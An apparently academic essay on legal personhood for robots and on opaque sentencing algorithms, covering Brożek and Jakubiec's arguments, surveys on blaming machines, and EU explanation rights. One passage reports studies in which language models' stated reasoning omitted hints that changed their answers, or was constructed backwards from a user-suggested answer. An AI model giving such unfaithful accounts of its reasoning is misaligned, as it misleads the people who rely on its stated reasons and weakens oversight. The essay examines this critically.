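Jankowska-Prochot nevertheless rejects punishments that carry moral condemnation, arguing that robots cannot reflect or suffer. This is close to Brożek and Jakubiec's view of blame, although she supports a status they thought unworkable. Since robots have no money, she suggests that producers, operators, owners or users should expect to pay for the damage, and human programmers would have to carry out the court's orders. It's not clear that the robot needs to be a legal subject for any of this, since a court could order the owner to have it reprogrammed.

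Ziemianin (2021), in *Civil legal personality of artificial intelligence*, describes a form of electronic personhood that does more to keep human beings liable. An electronic person would come into existence when someone entered it in a register. The register could also name programmers, creators or owners, who would bear part of the liability, much as the directors of a Polish limited company can be liable when the company's assets run out. Ziemianin did not think that existing AI justified the status, and would accept it later only if it made liability easier to assign. The fourth premise of Brożek and Jakubiec's 2017 argument is that no human being stands behind an autonomous machine as one stands behind a company, but a legislature could use this design to require one.

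### Rivers as a test

Brożek and Jakubiec cited New Zealand's Whanganui River only as a precedent for their first premise, but it is also a useful test of the rest of their argument. A 2017 statute made the river a legal person with rights and liabilities. Two guardians, one nominated by the government and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in the river, act in its name and take responsibility for its liabilities.

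This partly supports their argument, because the river can take part in legal life only through people who act for it, as they said of companies. The law also follows an existing belief, since the Whanganui tribes regard the river as a living ancestor. Arguably, the status works because it fits the folk concepts of the people who asked for it.

But the statute applies to everyone in New Zealand, including the many people who see the river as just water, and they can deal with its guardians without changing that view. If a river can have liabilities this way, a robot with a registered guardian and a fund probably can too. The river example therefore supports Brożek and Jakubiec's point that a legal person needs human beings behind it, but weakens their claim that a machine could not have them.

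A less successful case comes from India, where a court in the state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons in March 2017. The state government appealed, asking among other things who would have to pay if the rivers flooded and victims sued for damages, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July. The practical worry was who would pay, not whether a river can act. An electronic person without a properly financed fund could easily face the same problem.

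### Whether people refuse to see machines as agents

Whether people see machines as agents matters at least for criminal guilt. Brożek and Jakubiec supported their answer to this question mainly with the story of Mr Y, a likeable android whose friends stop treating him as an agent once they learn he is a machine. The results of later experiments are more mixed.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 participants a story about an agent that knowingly ran a risk of causing serious harm. Depending on the version, the agent was a human, a group or an AI-controlled robot, and the harm either happened or did not. Participants judged how wrong the action was, how much blame the agent deserved, whether it had been reckless and whether it had wanted to cause harm. The answers were fairly similar for all three agents.

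Stuart and Kneer tested whether people say a robot "knew" about a risk only metaphorically, as they might say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. Participants could say that the robot had mental states only in a metaphorical sense, but they were unwilling to do so. This is fairly strong evidence against the fifth premise. Unlike Mr Y's friends, these participants knew from the start that they were judging a robot.

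Brożek and Jakubiec could reply with their point about moving circles and rectangles, that people ascribe intentions to such things only within an isolated episode. Reading a short story and answering questions about it is an isolated episode. An odd result also supports them, since participants blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense a danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. If they are right, people are less willing to blame robots in the cases where a court would need them to.

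*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports an experiment with an AI system that people can actually use. The 410 participants rated the mental capacities of a language model and could then revise their decisions in light of its advice. Those who thought it more intelligent followed its advice more. Those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, tended to follow it less. Taking advice is very different from assigning blame, but the result suggests that adults judge a machine's capacity to think separately from its capacity to feel, as the children did with SmartBot. Evidence that people deny feelings to machines therefore does not establish that they also deny them agency.

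Some people also attribute feelings to machines. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, reported surveys from 2021 and 2023 with 3,500 American respondents in total. In 2023, one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. I think Brożek and Jakubiec would have expected lower numbers. However, rights of this kind would make an AI system a legal patient, and someone can support protecting it from cruelty without wanting to hold it legally responsible for its actions.

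Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked more directly about legal status in two studies with 3,559 participants in total, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Participants wanted to punish automated agents for wrongdoing even though they did not attribute mental states to them. They did not expect the punishment to deter anyone or to give the agents what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let the agents have assets or physical independence, which would leave nothing to take away as punishment.

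These results seem to conflict with the third premise. If people can understand responsibility only through beliefs and intentions, they should not want to punish something to which they ascribe neither. Yet the same people refused the conditions that would make punishment possible, so Brożek and Jakubiec may be right that a law punishing machines would not work, though partly for the wrong reason. The finding about mental states also conflicts with Stuart and Kneer's. The two teams used different scenarios and questions, and people may not have settled views about the minds of machines.

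Even if court practice could change people's views over time, as Waltermann suspects, the refusal to give machines assets would obstruct electronic personhood in the meantime, because a fund is an asset. A legislature could avoid this problem by leaving the money in the owner's name, but the arrangement would then amount to compulsory insurance.

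## The 2023 article on opaque algorithms in legal decisions

In 2023, six years after writing about machines that might have to answer for their own actions, Brożek and Jakubiec published *The black box problem revisited* with Michał Furman and Bartłomiej Kucharzyk. The paper is about machines that help courts decide cases, and it appears to be Jakubiec's most recent publication on AI. In it, the four researchers ask how far courts should worry about the black box problem, which is that often nobody can say how or why an algorithm reached a particular decision.

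The article's main example is an algorithm that helps judges sentence repeat offenders. It takes in data about an offender's life and crimes, along with a huge database of other repeat offenders' circumstances, sentences, behaviour in prison and lives after release. Nobody could read the database in a lifetime, but the algorithm proposes a sentence in seconds. It may have found, for example, that highly intelligent offenders without permanent jobs are more likely to reoffend, which would support a longer sentence. But the judge cannot tell whether the algorithm relied on that pattern or another.

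Brożek and colleagues think that talk of a black box runs together four problems:

1. Opacity: people cannot understand exactly what the algorithm does.
2. Strangeness: an algorithm does not seem to be the kind of thing that makes decisions.
3. Unpredictability: its results are often unexpected, and people dislike surprises.
4. Justification: a decision that nobody can trace back through its steps does not seem to be a justified one.

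They dismiss opacity and justification and keep the other two.

### Opacity

Brożek and colleagues argue that opacity cannot be the real problem with algorithms, because the human mind is more opaque and nobody objects to human judges on this ground. Programmers know how an algorithm works in general, because they designed it to look for patterns, but they do not know which pattern it used in a given case. People know even less about how a judge decides, since most human decisions seem to be unconscious and psychologists are still trying to discover how the mind finds patterns.

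The comparison between judges and algorithms is fair for general mechanisms, but an offender usually wants to know something more specific, such as whether his unemployment counted against him. Telling him that the system looks for patterns in other people's records doesn't answer that, and Brożek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the answer. Their comparison shows that judges and algorithms share this problem, but it can still do harm in both cases.

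The article cites Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner's *The human black-box* (2022), a set of psychological experiments on why people worry less about opaque humans than about opaque algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues concluded that people are under the illusion that they understand human decisions better, partly because they project their own way of deciding onto other humans more than onto algorithms. This is good evidence that the usual complaint about opaque algorithms is one-sided. But someone who learns that they never really understood judges could ask more of judges instead of asking less of algorithms.

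The claim that programmers know how their algorithms work is also outdated. It is reasonable for a program that searches a table of offenders. But the developers of a large language model, though they know how they trained it, have to reverse-engineer the finished model to find out what it learned to do, and so far they have managed this only in part.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already argued in 2019 that courts and others making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin presented an alternative with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Florida, these rules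 were about as accurate as COMPAS. When an understandable model works about as well as an opaque one, the fact that judges are opaque too is a poor reason to use the opaque model.

Rudin's example also partly supports Brożek and colleagues. A judge can see that the first rule applies to a 19-year-old man and still have no good legal reason to imprison him for longer. Making a decision transparent does not justify it, so Brożek and colleagues are right to treat opacity and justification as separate problems.

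An algorithm can also be opaque because a company keeps its decision rule secret for business reasons. Andrzej Porębski, who works at the same faculty as Jakubiec, calls this an "institutional black box". In *Institutional black boxes pose an even greater risk than algorithmic ones* (2024), he argues that such secrecy can defeat the transparency of even the simplest model. This happened to Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin who challenged his sentence because the judge had considered a COMPAS score. The company treated its method as a trade secret, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. The comparison with human minds does not hold here, because the company could have disclosed its method, while a judge could not disclose the workings of her brain.

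Although Brożek and colleagues dismiss concerns about opacity, they still recommend giving an algorithm's users, and anyone whose interests it affects, a simplified description of how it works. They accept that only specialists can follow a sophisticated algorithm in full.

### Strangeness

Brożek and colleagues think the deeper reason people distrust algorithms lies in folk psychology. They consider unfamiliarity, a possible alternative to opacity as the explanation, partly right but shallow. Steam engines, electricity and mobile phones also seemed mysterious until people got used to them.

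People accept a judge's decision because they interpret it in terms of the judge's beliefs and intentions. They do this so automatically that they do not notice they are interpreting. They can name the concepts they use, such as belief and desire, but cannot observe the mental processes that apply them. The judge's mind therefore seems transparent when it is not. People do not interpret an algorithm's output this way, because in folk psychology only people with rational minds and free will make decisions. Brożek and Jakubiec used the same premise in 2017 to argue that people would not accept a machine as a legal agent. The 2023 article uses it to explain why people are uneasy when a machine decides a case.

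Brożek and colleagues consider whether algorithms could come to seem less strange. Folk psychology differs between cultures, so it might evolve to include algorithms, but research in developmental psychology suggests that the distinction between physical and intentional causes is partly inborn. Brożek and colleagues think that people who know how an algorithm works will class it with physical causes. People may speak of a household robot as if it had intentions, but they are unlikely to speak that way about a "soulless" algorithm that has decided a court case or a medical treatment. The paper concludes that algorithms will continue to seem strange.

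Like the claim about Mr Y, this is a prediction about public opinion, and it has the same weakness. Some experiments on blaming machines have found people quite willing to ascribe knowledge to a robot. Brożek and colleagues also say that explanations of algorithms are worth having mainly because algorithms are strange, but that people cannot see an algorithm as intentional while they understand how it functions. A good explanation might therefore make the algorithm seem even less like a decision-maker.

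They could answer that explanations only need to make people comfortable with an algorithm's decisions, not make the algorithm seem human. They do recommend judging explanations by psychological criteria, such as understanding and trust, rather than technical ones. Understanding is a sensible criterion, but trust is riskier because a false explanation can also produce it.

### Unpredictability

To introduce the third problem, Brożek and colleagues imagine an absurdly complex machine-learning system that adds two numbers between 1 and 100 and has answered correctly several million times. They think nobody would question it, however obscure its workings, because it gives the answers people expect.

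People like certainty, and inconsistency produces what psychologists call epistemic emotions, such as curiosity, disorientation or anxiety. These emotions can be useful, as when Einstein's unease at a tiny mismatch between Mercury's motion and Newton's theory helped drive the search for general relativity. But they can also lead people to settle a question too early, and they make unexpected decisions unwelcome, whoever or whatever makes them. Yet people also want algorithms to find things in the data that humans would miss, and an algorithm that never surprised anyone would be of little use for that.

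But the adding machine may have a good reputation because anyone can check its answers, for example that 34 plus 58 is 92. If the sentencing algorithm proposes nine years where a judge expected four, nobody can similarly check whether the result reflects something important or a mistake. Unease about the nine years is then more than a dislike of surprises, because it is reasonable to be uneasy about a result that nobody can verify.

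Brożek and colleagues still see unpredictability as a problem but do not think it should stop courts from using algorithms. Even a surprising decision may be acceptable if people have a simplified description of the algorithm and a justification for its decision, though much depends on how good the justification is.

### Justification after the decision

Lawyers traditionally think of legal reasoning as a series of logical steps that ends in a decision. Brożek and colleagues think that, as in Haidt's model of moral judgement, the decision usually comes first and argument mostly defends it afterwards. If a decision is justified only when the reasons given for it produced it, then neither an algorithm's decisions nor most human ones are justified. Both kinds can be justified if someone only has to be able to defend them afterwards.

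Brożek and colleagues take the second view. They acknowledge that their dismissal of the justification problem depends on this view, and that the problem remains for anyone who thinks, like Kant, that a decision is justified by how it was made.

The article proposes a system that copies the human order of reaching a decision first and justifying it afterwards. An "intuitive" module uses machine learning to find patterns that connect types of cases with decisions, and proposes a decision. A "rational" module contains legal rules in a formal logic, probably one that allows for exceptions, and works backwards from the proposed decision to find legal grounds for it. The article compares this to the ancient Greek method of analysis, in which a mathematician assumes the result and reasons back to something already known. If the rational module cannot complete a justification, for example because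 of a contradiction, a feedback loop sends the decision back to the intuitive module.

The article describes this design only in general terms, but it is easy to apply to the repeat offender. Suppose a man is convicted of his third burglary and has repaid the victim. Suppose also that the law allows a sentence of one to eight years, but caps it at five if the offender has repaid the victim.

1. The intuitive module compares him with past offenders and proposes six years.
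2. The rational module looks for grounds that would support six years. It finds that six is within the general range and that his earlier convictions count against him.
3. It then finds the cap, which contradicts the proposal.
4. The feedback loop takes over. In the simpler version it vetoes the six years, and the intuitive module has to find another answer. In the more constructive version the two modules adjust the proposal together, perhaps trying five years and testing that.
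5. The rational module can justify five years, so the judge receives that figure with the legal grounds for it.

The loop is a real safeguard because it stops the system from recommending a sentence that the law forbids. It does much less to prevent improper reasons from influencing the choice between lawful sentences. Suppose the intuitive module favoured a long sentence because the man was unemployed. The justification mentions only his earlier convictions, so his lawyer will argue about those on appeal. If an employed man with the same record gets four years, the rational module can justify that sentence too. Each sentence looks fine on its own, because neither justification mentions that employment was the reason for the difference.

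Rudin made a related objection to after-the-fact explanations of black-box models. Such an explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. Brożek and colleagues can reply that their rational module produces justifications, not explanations. A justification does not describe what caused the decision, so it cannot be wrong about the cause. The distinction is fair, but people who read "five years, because of his earlier convictions" will probably take it as both a justification and an explanation.

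Recent research on language models suggests that people who rely on a system's stated reasons would often be misled. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. These models are now old, and a formal logic module would work differently from a language model writing out its thoughts. But the study illustrates how a system can give plausible reasons for an answer while omitting what changed it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another Anthropic study from 2025, traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a hard calculation. When a user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it to find intermediate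 steps that would lead there. Brożek and colleagues' rational module would do something similar, but by design and more openly.

Their main defence is that human judges do no better. A judge's written reasons may also be a rationalisation, and the law accepts them. On this view, the law should not demand more explanation from an algorithm than from a person, at least when the algorithm performs no worse. Jakubiec's later experimental work gives this some support. In *Does an education in law protect against the influence of ideology*, Dragon, Jakubiec and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Polish law students to decide simulated cases. First-year students were more likely to decide in line with their political views, while more advanced students tended to decide against theirs, which the researchers suggest may be overcorrection. The participants were students, not judges, and the interpretation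 was exploratory, but politics seems to have mattered in both groups.

The defence is a good reply to anyone who thinks that judges always report their true reasons, but it gives less support to the claim that algorithms should meet only the same standard. A court can run an algorithm again with one fact changed, such as giving the burglar a job, and see whether the sentence drops. It can't do that with a judge, who would remember the first case. The lack of such a check for judges is a weak reason not to use it on algorithms. A single algorithm may also sentence thousands of people, so a bad pattern in it can do more damage than one judge's prejudice. The condition that the algorithm must perform no worse is hard to apply to sentencing, because people disagree about what the right sentence is.

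### What EU law requires

EU law has moved towards requiring disclosure of the real basis of an automated decision. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

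The Court held that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This right is meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since most people could understand neither. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* similarly argues that technical difficulty is not a sufficient reason to abandon the right to an explanation.

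The ruling also deals with Porębski's institutional black boxes. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Brożek and colleagues' simplified description of the algorithm would partly meet this standard, because the Court wants something short and clear. Their justification module would fail it, because the reason it gives need not be the one behind the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet had rejected the woman because of her address and then found an acceptable financial reason, that reason would not be the principle it "actually applied". But the Court also said that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which could fix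 the design. The intuitive module could rerun the burglar's case as if he had a job. If the sentence were shorter, he would know to challenge the weight given to his unemployment.

The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and the regulation does not cover criminal sentencing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is a closer fit. It lets people ask for an explanation when someone uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them, if they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list of high-risk systems includes those that help courts apply the law to the facts, which should cover a sentencing aid. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

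This wording is easier to reconcile with Brożek and colleagues' position than the GDPR ruling is. A court could disclose that the system proposed five years, set out the legal grounds, and argue that it had given the main elements of the decision. But according to a recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An offender who never learns that his unemployment counted against him has a poor basis for appealing. Courts will have to decide which reading is right.

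It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the amendments did not specifically address keep their original dates. Formally, then, the right already applies. However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so a court could argue that there are no high-risk systems for the right to apply to until December 2027.
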